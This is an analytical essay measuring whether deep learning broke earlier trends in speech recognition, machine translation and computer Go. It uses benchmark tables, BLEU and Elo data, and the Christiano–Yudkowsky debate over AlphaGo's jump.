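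| Source of the earlier pace | Points removed per year | Share of error removed per year | Jump on the raw scale | Jump on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading results, 1995 to 2004 | 2.9 | 10% | 3.0 years | 3.6 years |
| Cambridge on the 1998 test, 1998 to 2000 | 3.0 | 8% | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
| Best systems on the 2003 test, 2003 to 2004 | 2.9 | 15% | 3.1 years | 2.5 years |

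The jump is about two and a half to five years, close to AI Impacts' estimate of three to six years for AlexNet. With the 2,000-hour Gaussian system as the baseline, it is less than a tenth of a year on either scale.

The second assumption is weaker. If the older method's progress had slowed after 2004 to less than 0.9 points a year, or to less than about 4% of the remaining error, the same-data comparison would show a jump of ten years or more. Such a slowdown is quite possible, but there was no telephone contest in those years, so nobody has the data to show it. Estimating the pace from a gap in the record would also make almost any later advance look enormous.

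Against the longer-run exponential trend, however, there was no discontinuity. A straight line through the leading results of 1995 and 2004 would have reached zero errors around the end of 2009, so it is useless as a forecast. An exponential curve through the same two points predicts an error rate of about 4.8% by May 2015. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reported a new low of 8.0% that month, on a test where later systems made fewer errors than on the 2004 one. After four years of deep networks, the record was still behind the 1995–2004 exponential trend.

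### Human parity on Switchboard

Progress after 2011 was fast. The next table shows results over time on both halves of the 2000 test. The second half comes from CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and family, who speak more casually than strangers do.

| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge program, 2000 | 19.3% | 31.4% |
| Seide and colleagues' network, 2011 | 16.1% | |
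| IBM program, 2015 | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| IBM program, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft's human transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's best human transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |

From 2011 to 2017, the error rate on the Switchboard half fell by about 17% a year, compared with 10% a year from 1995 to 2004. This comparison overstates the change, because the 2011 figure comes from a single-pass program and the later ones from elaborate combinations of networks. IBM's 2015 system also had nearly 2,000 hours of training data. But better networks account for much of the gain, since an earlier IBM system trained only on Switchboard calls, like the 2011 network, reached 10.4%.

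IBM's results on two older test sets cover a longer period. Its error fell from 16.1% in 2004 to 10.2% in 2017 on the 2003 test, and from 15.2% to 10.1% on the 2004 test. The 2017 figures are for one network with a fairly simple language model, and the complete system would have done better. On the Switchboard half of the 2000 test, the complete system made about a quarter fewer errors than that network alone. Even with a similar reduction on the two older tests, error would have fallen by an average of about 5% or 6% a year over the thirteen years, slower than in the contest years.

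Researchers long put the human word error rate on Switchboard at 4%. Microsoft's 2016 paper *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* traced that figure to a "personal communication" whose source was unclear. Microsoft therefore hired professional transcribers to work on the test from 2000, and they got 5.9% of the words wrong in the Switchboard half. Microsoft's program got 5.8% wrong, and the company announced that the program had matched human performance.

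IBM checked the human figure a few months later. Three transcribers listened to each recording several times, and a fourth corrected their work (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*). The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, lower than either company's program had achieved. On CallHome the best transcriber scored 6.8%, far below Microsoft's human figure of 11.3%, mainly because IBM's transcriber left out fewer words. Whether machines had caught up therefore depended on small differences in how carefully people worked.

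The Switchboard half also favours the machines. Of its 40 speakers, 36 appear in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations, and Saon and colleagues note that their networks are very good at memorising training speech. This overlap affects the networks' scores more than the human ones, so CallHome is the better measure of performance on unfamiliar voices.

By 2022 the lowest published error rate on the Switchboard half was 4.3%, better than IBM's best transcriber but slightly worse than the old 4% estimate. The system's developers acknowledged that most of the test speakers were in the training data and that they had tuned some settings on the test itself. The pace of improvement had dropped to about 5% a year.

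### Constantin's survey of other fields

In 2017 the writer Sarah Constantin collected performance charts from several areas of AI and asked whether deep learning had broken the earlier trend in each.

| Area | Evidence | Did deep learning break the trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | ImageNet winners, error rates on handwritten digits | Yes |
| Speech recognition | Conversational speech tests, company figures | Yes |
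| Translation | Scores from contests and companies | Unclear |
| Arcade games | Scores relative to a human tester | Unclear |
| Chess and Go | Elo ratings | No |
| Other language tasks | Word analogies, question answering, detecting paraphrases | No |

The verdict on translation was unclear because the scores came from tests that were too different to compare, and the verdict on arcade games was unclear because there were no scores from before deep learning. The question answering chart showed a jump around 2006, eight years before anyone applied neural networks to that test. Constantin suggested that deep learning might work best on sights and sounds and help less with tasks that depend on symbols or concepts.

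Constantin judged the charts by eye and did not convert any break into years, so a "yes" in the table does not imply a jump of ten years or more. The choice of scale also led Constantin to write at first that progress in image recognition was slowing down. Constantin withdrew the claim after a reader pointed out that accuracy cannot rise above 100%. On a logarithmic scale, the ImageNet results improved at a roughly steady rate from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

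For speech, Constantin dated the break to 2011, when networks like those of Seide and colleagues arrived. This is true of systems with the same training data and a single pass, but not of the best systems overall. Constantin also doubted whether the breaks in speech and images were larger than the extra computing power would have produced, and the charts could not show whether they were.

The "no" for language tasks is weaker than it looks, because none of the leading programs on the analogy test used deep learning, and neither did the best program at detecting paraphrases. The charts for those two tests show only that neural networks had not taken the lead by 2017, not how large a jump they would make when they did.

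## Machine translation: neural networks against earlier scores

Constantin drew no conclusion about translation, but a few researchers ran old and new systems on the same test, and their results allow a rough estimate. When Google Translate switched to neural networks in 2016, its more than 500 million monthly users saw a far more abrupt change than researchers did.

### From phrases to whole sentences

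Google Translate launched in 2006 with phrase-based statistical translation. A program of this kind learns from a large stock of existing translations, such as the bilingual records of the Canadian Parliament, and builds a table of words and short phrases with their likely equivalents. To translate a new sentence *s*, it splits the sentence into phrases, looks up candidates for each, and searches for the complete translation *t* with the highest score:

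score(*s*, *t*) = λ₁*h*₁(*s*, *t*) + λ₂*h*₂(*s*, *t*) + …

Each *h* measures one feature of the candidate, such as how common its phrase translations are or how natural its word order is, and each λ is a weight. Sennrich's talk *Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes research on this method as mainly a search for better features. The method's main weakness, as Le and Schuster (2016) explain in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, is that it translates phrases largely independently of one another.

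A neural system works on the whole sentence. One network, the encoder, turns the original into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). Another, the decoder, produces the translation one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the original and the words it has already produced, so the probability of a whole translation is

P(*t* | *s*) = P(*t*₁ | *s*) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁, *s*) × P(*t*₃ | *t*₁, *t*₂, *s*) × …

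An attention mechanism gives more weight at each step to the parts of the original that matter most for the next word.

Early networks had a fixed vocabulary and failed on rare words. In Sennrich's example, one network translated "indoor temperature" into German with a placeholder for an unknown word, and another wrote *Innenpool* ("indoor pool"). From 2015 researchers split words into shorter pieces, which let a network assemble *Innentemperatur* from two parts.

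### What BLEU measures

The usual measure of translation quality in these years was BLEU, which compares a program's output with a human reference translation. It calculates the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, and the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by 100, with a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference.

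Suppose the reference is "The old man sat down on the bench".

| Translation | Single words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The elderly man sat down on the bench | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 71 |
| The old man sat down on the beach | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 84 |

The harmless synonym lowers the score more than the real mistake does, because it falls near the middle of the sentence and breaks up more sequences. Researchers add up the counts over thousands of sentences, which evens out much of this noise, but some bias remains. In a 2016 contest, human judges ranked an English–German program based on hand-written rules above a phrase-based one, although the rule-based program had a BLEU score of 23.4 and the phrase-based one had 28.4.

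BLEU points from different tests are not comparable. Some texts are harder than others, some languages offer more ways to say the same thing, and a test with several reference translations gives a program more chances to match. The University of Edinburgh's 2016 neural system scored 24.7 on a 2013 English–German test and 34.2 on the 2016 one. Its lead over Edinburgh's phrase-based system also differed, from 3.2 points on the older test to 5.8 on the newer one.

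### The trend at the WMT contests

The main public record of progress is WMT, an annual translation contest that began in 2006. Its organisers choose new texts each year, so the winning scores can't be reliably compared across years. Sennrich's talk *Neural Machine Translation: Breaking the Performance Plateau* (2016) avoids this problem by comparing systems on the same test. On the 2007 English–German test, the best system of 2007 scored 14.6 and a 2014 system scored 23.6, a gain of about 1.3 points a year.

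Sennrich's two talks also give scores on the 2013 English–German test for systems from several years. The syntax-based systems are statistical programs that use grammatical structure.

| Method | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 | |
| Neural | | | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

Neural translation scores rose by 5.8 points between 2015 and 2016, but more than half of that gain was catching up with the previous best score. The best score in the table rose by 2.7 points, from 22.0 to 24.7. The number of years of progress this jump represents depends on the earlier trend.

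| Earlier trend | Points per year | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Best system of 2007 to the 2014 system, on the 2007 test | 1.3 | 1.1 years |
| Best statistical system each year, 2013 to 2015 | 0.85 | 2.2 years |
| Best statistical system each year, 2013 to 2016 | 0.6 | 3.5 years |
| Phrase-based systems only, 2013 to 2016 | 0.4 | 8.8 years |

The last row overstates the jump because it leaves out syntax-based systems, which were ahead by 2015. Measuring the phrase-based pace only up to 2015 would make the jump almost 15 years, but that pace is based on a rise of half a point in two years. The first row has the longest baseline, though its pace comes from a different test. One to four years is the most defensible range, a little below the estimates for AlexNet and for the 2011 speech network.

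### Two years of research

Neural translation went from a promising idea to a clear lead in about two years. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), a New York Times Magazine article, reports that three papers supplied the necessary theory within about a week in September 2014. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) lists the results that followed on the 2014 English–French test.

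| System | Date | BLEU, single system | BLEU, several networks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 2014 | 37.0 | |
| Early neural network | late 2014 | 33.1 | 37.5 |
| Baidu's neural network | June 2016 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Google's neural network | September 2016 | 39.9 | 41.2 |

The early network beat the phrase-based score by half a point, and only when its developers combined several copies. Google's system was less than a point ahead of the one that Baidu, a Chinese search company, had described three months earlier. That lead came from an extra stage of training aimed directly at BLEU, and human raters saw no benefit from it. Without that stage, Google's scores were 39.0 and 40.4, no better than Baidu's. Google's system was therefore an ordinary improvement on this test.

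The neural entries were competitive at the 2015 contest. Kyunghyun Cho, who worked on the University of Montreal's entry, told Communications of the ACM that this was the first time Google's system had done no better than the academic ones. Much of the next year's gain came from additional training text. On one English–German test, networks trained only on human translations scored 23.6, while a syntax-based system scored 24.4. Edinburgh's team then used a network to translate ordinary German text into English and added the resulting pairs to the training data, which raised the score to 26.5.

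In 2016 Edinburgh's neural system was the best, or tied for best, in seven of eight translation directions among entries that used only the contest's own training data. Sennrich uses the human ratings in Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, to compare Edinburgh's system with an online translation service on translations from four languages into English. On average, Edinburgh's ratings were 13% higher for fluency but only 1% higher for preserving the meaning, and the ratings for meaning were lower for Romanian and Russian. So the jump that year was mostly in how natural the English sounded.

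### Google's 60% cut in errors

Wu and colleagues report that the neural system reduced translation errors by about 60% compared with Google's phrase-based product. The figure is based on ratings, not a count of errors. People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences per language pair from 0 ("completely nonsense") to 6 (perfect). The neural system closed about 60% of the gap in ratings between the phrase-based product and human translators.

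| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% | 25% |

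Measured against a perfect score, as in the last column, the same ratings show an improvement of 25% to 49%. The human score is arguably a fair benchmark, since even professional translations rarely get a 6 and some raters did not fully understand the sentences, but using it roughly doubles the headline figure. The sentences were also taken from Wikipedia and news sites and rated in isolation, which hides mistakes that depend on the surrounding text. Le and Schuster acknowledge that the system still dropped words and mistranslated names.

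### A decade of progress overnight

Lewis-Kraus wrote that Google's neural system had brought overnight gains roughly equal to those the old system had made in its entire lifetime. *Found in translation*, Google's November 2016 launch announcement, similarly claims more improvement in one leap than in the previous ten years combined.

The magazine's claim is based on a measurement described later in the same article. Around March 2016, about eight months before the launch, Google compared a prototype with the existing product on English and French. The prototype scored 7 BLEU points higher, and 0.4 points higher on the 0-to-6 scale of human ratings. The 0.4-point lead matched the old system's gains since its own launch.

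If 0.4 points took the old system ten years, the prototype was ten years ahead, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. BLEU gives a similar figure. Macduff Hughes, the director of Google Translate, told the neural team that the old system had not gained even half of the prototype's 7 points in the previous four years. At that rate, 7 points would be at least eight years of progress. But Hughes was describing a slow period. The old system may have improved faster over the whole decade, in which case the jump in BLEU would represent fewer years of progress.

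There is little evidence for the ten-year figure. It comes from one language pair, and neither Google nor Lewis-Kraus gives the old system's ratings year by year, so nobody outside the company can check the baseline. The finished system's ratings do agree with the prototype's, with an average gain of 0.44 over the six directions in the table above.

This jump differs from the one to four years at WMT partly because the two comparisons measure different things. WMT scores tracked neural translation from when it was still worse than the old method, and recorded each improvement after that. Google's users got none of those improvements until the company replaced its product, which it could not do until the network was fast enough. In February 2016, the prototype took ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. In Google's tests, users noticed an eightfold slowdown but not a fivefold one.

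Google also had far more resources than the academic teams. Its collection of translations was a hundred to a thousand times larger than the public ones. Google expanded the project from three people to more than thirty by April 2016, added 2,000 graphics processors for training, and ran the finished system on chips it had designed for neural networks. The jump in the product therefore reflects more data and computing power as well as a better method.

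Speakers of any one language saw Google Translate improve in a single step. In November 2016 Jun Rekimoto, a computer scientist in Tokyo, used it to translate a passage of Hemingway from Japanese back into English, and the result closely resembled the original. A day earlier, it would have produced barely grammatical English from the same text. The November launch covered eight languages, and Google planned to add about eight more each month, so the change across the whole product was spread over a year or more.

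Anyone following the WMT results would have known by the summer of 2016 that a better method existed, but not when it would reach the public. In early 2016 Hughes thought the conversion might take three years, but it took nine months. In 2014 Hinton had expected the follow-up research to take at least five more years.

### Little data and unfamiliar subjects

Phrase-based systems kept their lead where there was little text to learn from. Neural systems performed poorly in LORELEI, a US defence research programme on languages with few translated texts. A phrase-based program can reuse a translation that appears only once or twice in its training text, while a network needs many examples to adjust its millions of parameters. Wu and colleagues list scores consistent with this. Early single networks scored about 11% below the phrase-based system on English–French, with 36 million sentence pairs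 to learn from, and 18% below it on English–German, with 5 million. The networks and the languages also differed, so the amount of data is only part of the explanation.

Very large collections of text were also a problem, because early networks took so long to train on them. Networks were also weak on unfamiliar subject matter. When trained on one kind of text and tested on another, they could produce a fluent sentence with little connection to the original, an error that readers find harder to notice than broken grammar. For such uses, the switch to neural translation in 2016 would have been no advance.

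### Large language models at WMT

Scores rose quickly after 2016. On the 2014 English–German test, the phrase-based record was 20.7, and Google's combined networks reached 26.3 in September 2016. NLP-progress' *Machine translation* lists a 2018 score of 35.0 for a system that learned from large amounts of machine-translated text. Scores therefore rose by more than four points a year after Google's result, compared with 1.3 a year before neural networks. As with ImageNet, the faster yearly gains may have mattered more than the initial jump, although Edinburgh's system gained only 1.3 points in 2017.

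Large language models, which learn to predict text in general, have since overtaken programs built only for translation. The subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) says that the era of these models has arrived but translation is not yet solved. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs, while human translations were in the top group in only six of 15 pairs. Dranch (2025), a co-organiser, reports in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below large language models on every task.

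*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its own translation models, scores many systems on texts from the 2026 contest. It uses language models as judges, which agree with human ratings better than BLEU does.

| System | 2026 contest, first judge | 2026 contest, second judge | FLORES-200, first judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 | 81.7 | 95.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 | 81.3 | 95.1 |
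| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 | 79.2 | 94.6 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 | 67.0 | 89.1 |

The "first judge" is the average of two models' scores. FLORES-200 is an older public test, and the figures here are for translation between English and 31 other languages. GPT-6.1 Sol leads Microsoft Translator by 23 points on the contest texts under one judging method and 15 under the other, but by only 6 on FLORES-200. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which ranks the contest's systems with another automatic judge, also places a general-purpose model, GPT 5.5, consistently near the top.

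These leads show that language models now translate better, but not how many years of progress they brought. Measuring that would require scores for successive generations of the older systems on the same texts with the same judge, which WMT's yearly results don't provide. In 2025 the organisers picked harder texts because systems had become so good, and the 2026 rules added instructions that a translation must follow and changed the method of human evaluation (WMT, 2026). BLEU scores don't solve the problem either, since BLEU penalises good translations that differ in wording from the reference. Language models clearly changed which systems lead the contest, but we cannot tell from the available scores whether they broke the trend in quality.

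## AlphaGo against three decades of progress in computer Go

Go programs have a longer record than speech or translation systems, with publicised games against people since the 1980s. Playing strength also has no equivalent of a zero error rate to limit how far a new program can get ahead. The record is enough to measure AlphaGo's jump in years of earlier progress. Estimates range from less than two years to more than fifty, depending on the version of AlphaGo and the part of the earlier trend used for comparison.

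### Ranks, stones and Elo points

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Beginners start at around 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as they improve. Amateur dan ranks come next, rising from 1 dan to as high as 9 dan on the KGS Go Server, a website where people and programs play each other. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan.

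One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, so stones also serve as a unit of strength. If a 2 dan places four stones on the board before a 6 dan moves, the game should be roughly even. Professional ranks are closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts each professional rank as a third of a stone, which puts a professional 1 dan at about amateur 6⅓ dan and a professional 9 dan at amateur 9 dan. It counts a handicap of *n* stones as a strength difference of *n* − ½ stones.

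AlphaGo's developers at DeepMind, a Google company, preferred Elo ratings. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) equates one amateur dan on the KGS Go server with 230 Elo points. A player with that lead should win about 79% of games.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. From 2006 the strongest programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of continuations by simulating thousands of games from the current position. In each simulation the program follows the tree downwards, favouring moves that have done well so far and moves it has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree it finishes the game with quick, partly random moves (a playout) and uses the result to update its record of every move on the path.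 When time runs out, it plays the move it tried most often.

AlphaGo kept this search and added two neural networks. The policy network learned from about 30 million positions in strong players' games, and estimates how likely an expert would be to choose each legal move. It picked the expert's actual move 57% of the time, while the best earlier program managed 44%. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, and learned from 30 million games that AlphaGo's policy network played against itself. In position *s*, the search picks the move *a* with the highest

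*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*), where *u*(*s*, *a*) is proportional to *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability the policy network gives it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus *u* steers the search first towards moves that an expert might play, and it shrinks as *N* grows. When the search reaches a leaf of the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one playout.

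DeepMind also measured AlphaGo with parts missing.

| Version, on one machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Both networks and playouts | 2,890 |
| No value network | 2,416 |
| No playouts | 2,177 |
| Policy network alone, without any search | 1,517 |
| Playouts alone, without either network | 1,457 |

Crazy Stone, the best commercial program in the same tournament, was rated 1,929. Without its networks, AlphaGo was rated almost 500 points lower. The policy network added about 960 points and the value network another 470, so AlphaGo's advantage came from the networks rather than from a better version of the old search.

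### A stone a year, with two pauses

About two years before AlphaGo's first match, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) concluded that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Hardware accounted for roughly half of the improvement. Doubling a program's computing power added about 100 Elo points, but fewer at higher levels of play.

The best early evidence of progress comes from prizes that Taiwan's Ing Foundation offered until 2000. Each year's champion program could play three strong young players, and winning with a smaller handicap earned more money. Programs won with handicaps of 17 stones in 1991, 15 and 13 in 1995, and 11 in 1997, a gain of six stones in six years. No program won the next prize, for nine stones.

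Records from this period are unreliable because a person could learn to beat a particular program. In 1995, two of three youth champions lost to the program HandTalk after giving it a 13-stone handicap. In 1998, Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur of only 5 kyu, studied HandTalk's weaknesses over many games and then beat a commercial version after giving it at least 17 stones. Grace also reports a warning by the programmer David Fotland that estimates of programs' strength from before they played on KGS are poor.

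The next table lists notable wins by programs on the full board, mostly from the record of matches kept by computer-go.info.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 | Goliath | young 5 dan amateurs | 17 |
| November 1997 | HandTalk | trainee professionals | 11 |
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, professional 8 dan | 9 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, professional 4 dan | 7 |
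| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, professional 6 dan | 5 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, professional 9 dan | 4 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, professional 9 dan | 4 |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho, professional 9 dan | 4 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, professional 2 dan | none |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, professional 9 dan | none |
| March 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi, professional 9 dan | 3 |
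| July 2016 | Zen | Hye-Yeon Cho, professional 9 dan | 2 |
| March 2017 | Fine Art and DeepZenGo | Ryo Ichiriki, professional 7 dan | none |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world | none |

Progress was much more uneven than "a stone a year" suggests. The Go programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto recalls very slow progress until 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search first made programs stronger as hardware improved. In *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, he counts neural networks and better learning from self-play as two further jumps. From August 2008 to March 2012, the handicap that programs needed against top professionals fell from nine stones to four, where it stayed for four years.

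Ranks on KGS followed the same pattern. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a thread on a Go players' forum, yoyoma reports that Zen first held 3 dan in August 2010 and reached 5 dan less than a year later. *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (yoyoma, 2012) reports that Zen was at 6 dan by March 2012. Zen had gained three ranks in 19 months, but it took almost four more years to reach 7 dan, on 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. These ranks slightly overstate the programs' strength because they came from very fast games, and Zen was typically about one stone weaker at slower speeds.

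Two long matches confirm the second pause. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 without a handicap in 2014 and beat Zen by the same score in 2015.

CGOS, a server on which Go programs play one another automatically, was offline from 2012 to 2015. Yamashita (2020), in *CGOS max rating graph*, reports slow progress from 2006 to 2012 and a big jump in 2016, after programmers had introduced deep learning. Because of the gap, the graph cannot show whether, or by how much, programs had already improved between 2012 and 2015.

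### Four versions of AlphaGo

DeepMind built several versions of AlphaGo in two years. The version that beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 had a rating of about 3,140. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) gives the ratings of later versions. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol 4–1, used larger networks and had a rating of 3,739. AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero, revealed in October 2017, learned entirely from games against itself and reached 5,185.

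AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master in 89 of 100 games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives the same score for Zero against the version that beat Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017, so Master's rating can also be used for that version.

Games against people anchor the lower part of this scale. Fan Hui had a rating of 2,908 before his match against AlphaGo. They played ten games, five of them informal, and AlphaGo won eight. That implies a lead of about 240 points, close to the 236-point gap between their ratings. AlphaGo Lee's four wins in five games against Lee Sedol also imply a lead of about 240 points, which would put him near 3,500, although five games are too few for a precise figure.

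Once a program wins every game against humans, those games can only set a minimum for its lead. Master won all 60 of its games, but opponents with a 5% chance of winning each game would still lose 60 in a row about one time in twenty, so the result supports a lead of at least 500 points over them. Master's rating implies a lead of about 1,350 points over Lee Sedol. The remaining 850 points depend on games between programs, most importantly between versions of AlphaGo.

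Ratings from games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in strength. An Elo rating treats strength as a single number, so a program that beats its predecessor 90% of the time is rated as if it had improved just as much against every other opponent. But successive versions share much of their design and many of their weaknesses, and each learns mainly from games between closely related versions. DeepMind adopted a new network for AlphaGo Zero's training only if it beat the current best one in more than 55% of their games. That rule rewards skill against a near copy, including tricks that might not work against a different opponent. The exaggeration may grow over many such steps.

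In DeepMind's handicap games, single-machine AlphaGo won somewhat less often than the ratings predict. With four extra stones for its opponent, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, compared with a predicted 89%, and 86% against Zen, compared with a predicted 94%. Both predictions are above the margins of error that Silver, Huang and colleagues give for the results.

Dickhut's matches provide a rough outside check. He beat the two programs 6–2 in total, which puts him about 190 points above them. Fan Hui was a little more than two ranks above Dickhut on the European rating list, or about 500 points at 230 per rank. That puts Fan about 700 points above the old programs, compared with 979 above Crazy Stone on DeepMind's scale. Using the lower figure would reduce AlphaGo's jump by nearly a year and a half of progress, at 200 points a year. But we can't tell which figure is closer from eight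 games played at a much slower pace than DeepMind's tournament.

### Christiano's ten years

In September 2021 the researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, argued over how large AlphaGo's jump had been. In the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano gives two estimates, the second about twice the first.

Christiano's first estimate measured progress in stones. He took the programs of 2012 to be 4 or 5 dan, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later to be four or five stones stronger. One of those stones came from using more computing power during play. At the trend rate of one stone a year, this version was roughly on schedule, and the best humans were another one or two stones ahead. AlphaGo Zero then added about eight stones, which put AlphaGo seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. About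 three of those were due to computing power, so Christiano suggested that AlphaGo was six years ahead.

Yudkowsky objected to stones as a unit, and Christiano redid the sum in Elo points. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above "the 2012 system", and earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year. The gap was therefore worth 16 years of progress, of which about five had passed:

3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule.

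Christiano subtracted at least two years for the hardware used during play, and a further amount because self-play overstates differences at the top of the scale. This left an estimate of seven to nine years. In a note added later, he raised his best guess to ten, "which I agree is just a lot bigger than 5". He said he had also underestimated how much of the gap lay between the old programs and Lee Sedol.

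The hardware deduction is plausible. Running AlphaGo on many machines instead of one raised its rating by 250 points, or 1.25 years of progress at Christiano's rate. A two-year deduction would equal 400 points, which would take 16 times as much computing power at Grace's 100 points per doubling. Only the computing power beyond the usual growth should count, though, because hardware improvements had already contributed about half of the old trend.

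The baseline is less secure. Christiano's 3,200 points closely match the 3,256-point difference between AlphaGo Zero and Crazy Stone in DeepMind's tournament, but DeepMind tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, not a program from 2012. It is a reasonable substitute for one only if the old programs had barely improved in between. The KGS ranks suggest that this was so, since Zen was 6 dan in March 2012 and Silver, Huang and colleagues also list Crazy Stone and Zen at 6 dan. But then the programs were gaining far less than 200 points a year when AlphaGo arrived, and Christiano's calculation includes three years of progress that the old methods seem not to have made.

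### Yudkowsky's objection to stones

Yudkowsky objected to the unit in which Christiano had first measured the jump, and gave no figure of his own in years. He argued that Elo is the obvious measure of playing strength, and that someone who later converts the record to handicap stones and finds a smaller jump may have searched for a unit that makes the result look predictable. He asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He considered going from a 5 dan amateur to a 9 dan professional in four years an enormous leap. He also suspected that the programs had earned their 5 dan rank under favourable conditions, such as particular time limits.

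The forum reports support him on this last point, since Zen was about a stone weaker in slower games. If the 2012 programs were weaker than their ranks suggest, the jump was larger.

Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, 230 in DeepMind's conversion, and not a literal handicap, so calling the unit a stone could not make any gain look smaller. Yudkowsky accepted this. Christiano also replied that the graph of earlier progress was older than AlphaGo, so the unit was not invented to explain AlphaGo away. Grace had indeed published the trend in stones in 2013, because people had recorded the strength of Go programs in stones and ranks.

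DeepMind's own figures suggest that 230 Elo points per stone is too high for the earlier trend. GnuGo, a program from before Monte Carlo tree search, was 5 kyu on KGS and was rated 431 in DeepMind's tournament. Crazy Stone was ten ranks higher and was rated 1,929, a difference of about 150 points per rank. The value of a handicap also rose with strength. Four stones raised the rating of Pachi, a 2 dan program, by 458 points, Zen's by 525 and Crazy Stone's by 597. If a stone is worth fewer points among weak players, steady progress of a stone a year was slower in Elo than Christiano assumed, and AlphaGo was further ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky was therefore right to be wary of stones, although the problem is converting them to Elo rather than hindsight.

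### One jump or several

AI Impacts listed Go as an important case to check, but it has not published a measurement that could settle whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity. It has completed a study of chess, *Historic trends in chess AI*, but none of Go. Its *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats Grace's figure of one stone a year and adds no data from after 2013.

The next table shows the results of applying the group's formula to DeepMind's ratings, without deductions for hardware or self-play. The first three columns of results start from March 2012, on the assumption that the best program then was as strong as the 2015 Crazy Stone. The last column starts from October 2015.

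| Version | Lead over Crazy Stone | From 2012, 230 points a year | From 2012, 200 points a year | From 2012, 150 points a year | From 2015, 200 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 1,215 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 4.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 1,810 | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 8.1 years | 8.6 years |
| Master, January 2017 | 2,929 | 7.9 years | 9.8 years | 14.7 years | 13.4 years |
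| Zero, October 2017 | 3,256 | 8.6 years | 10.7 years | 16.1 years | 14.2 years |

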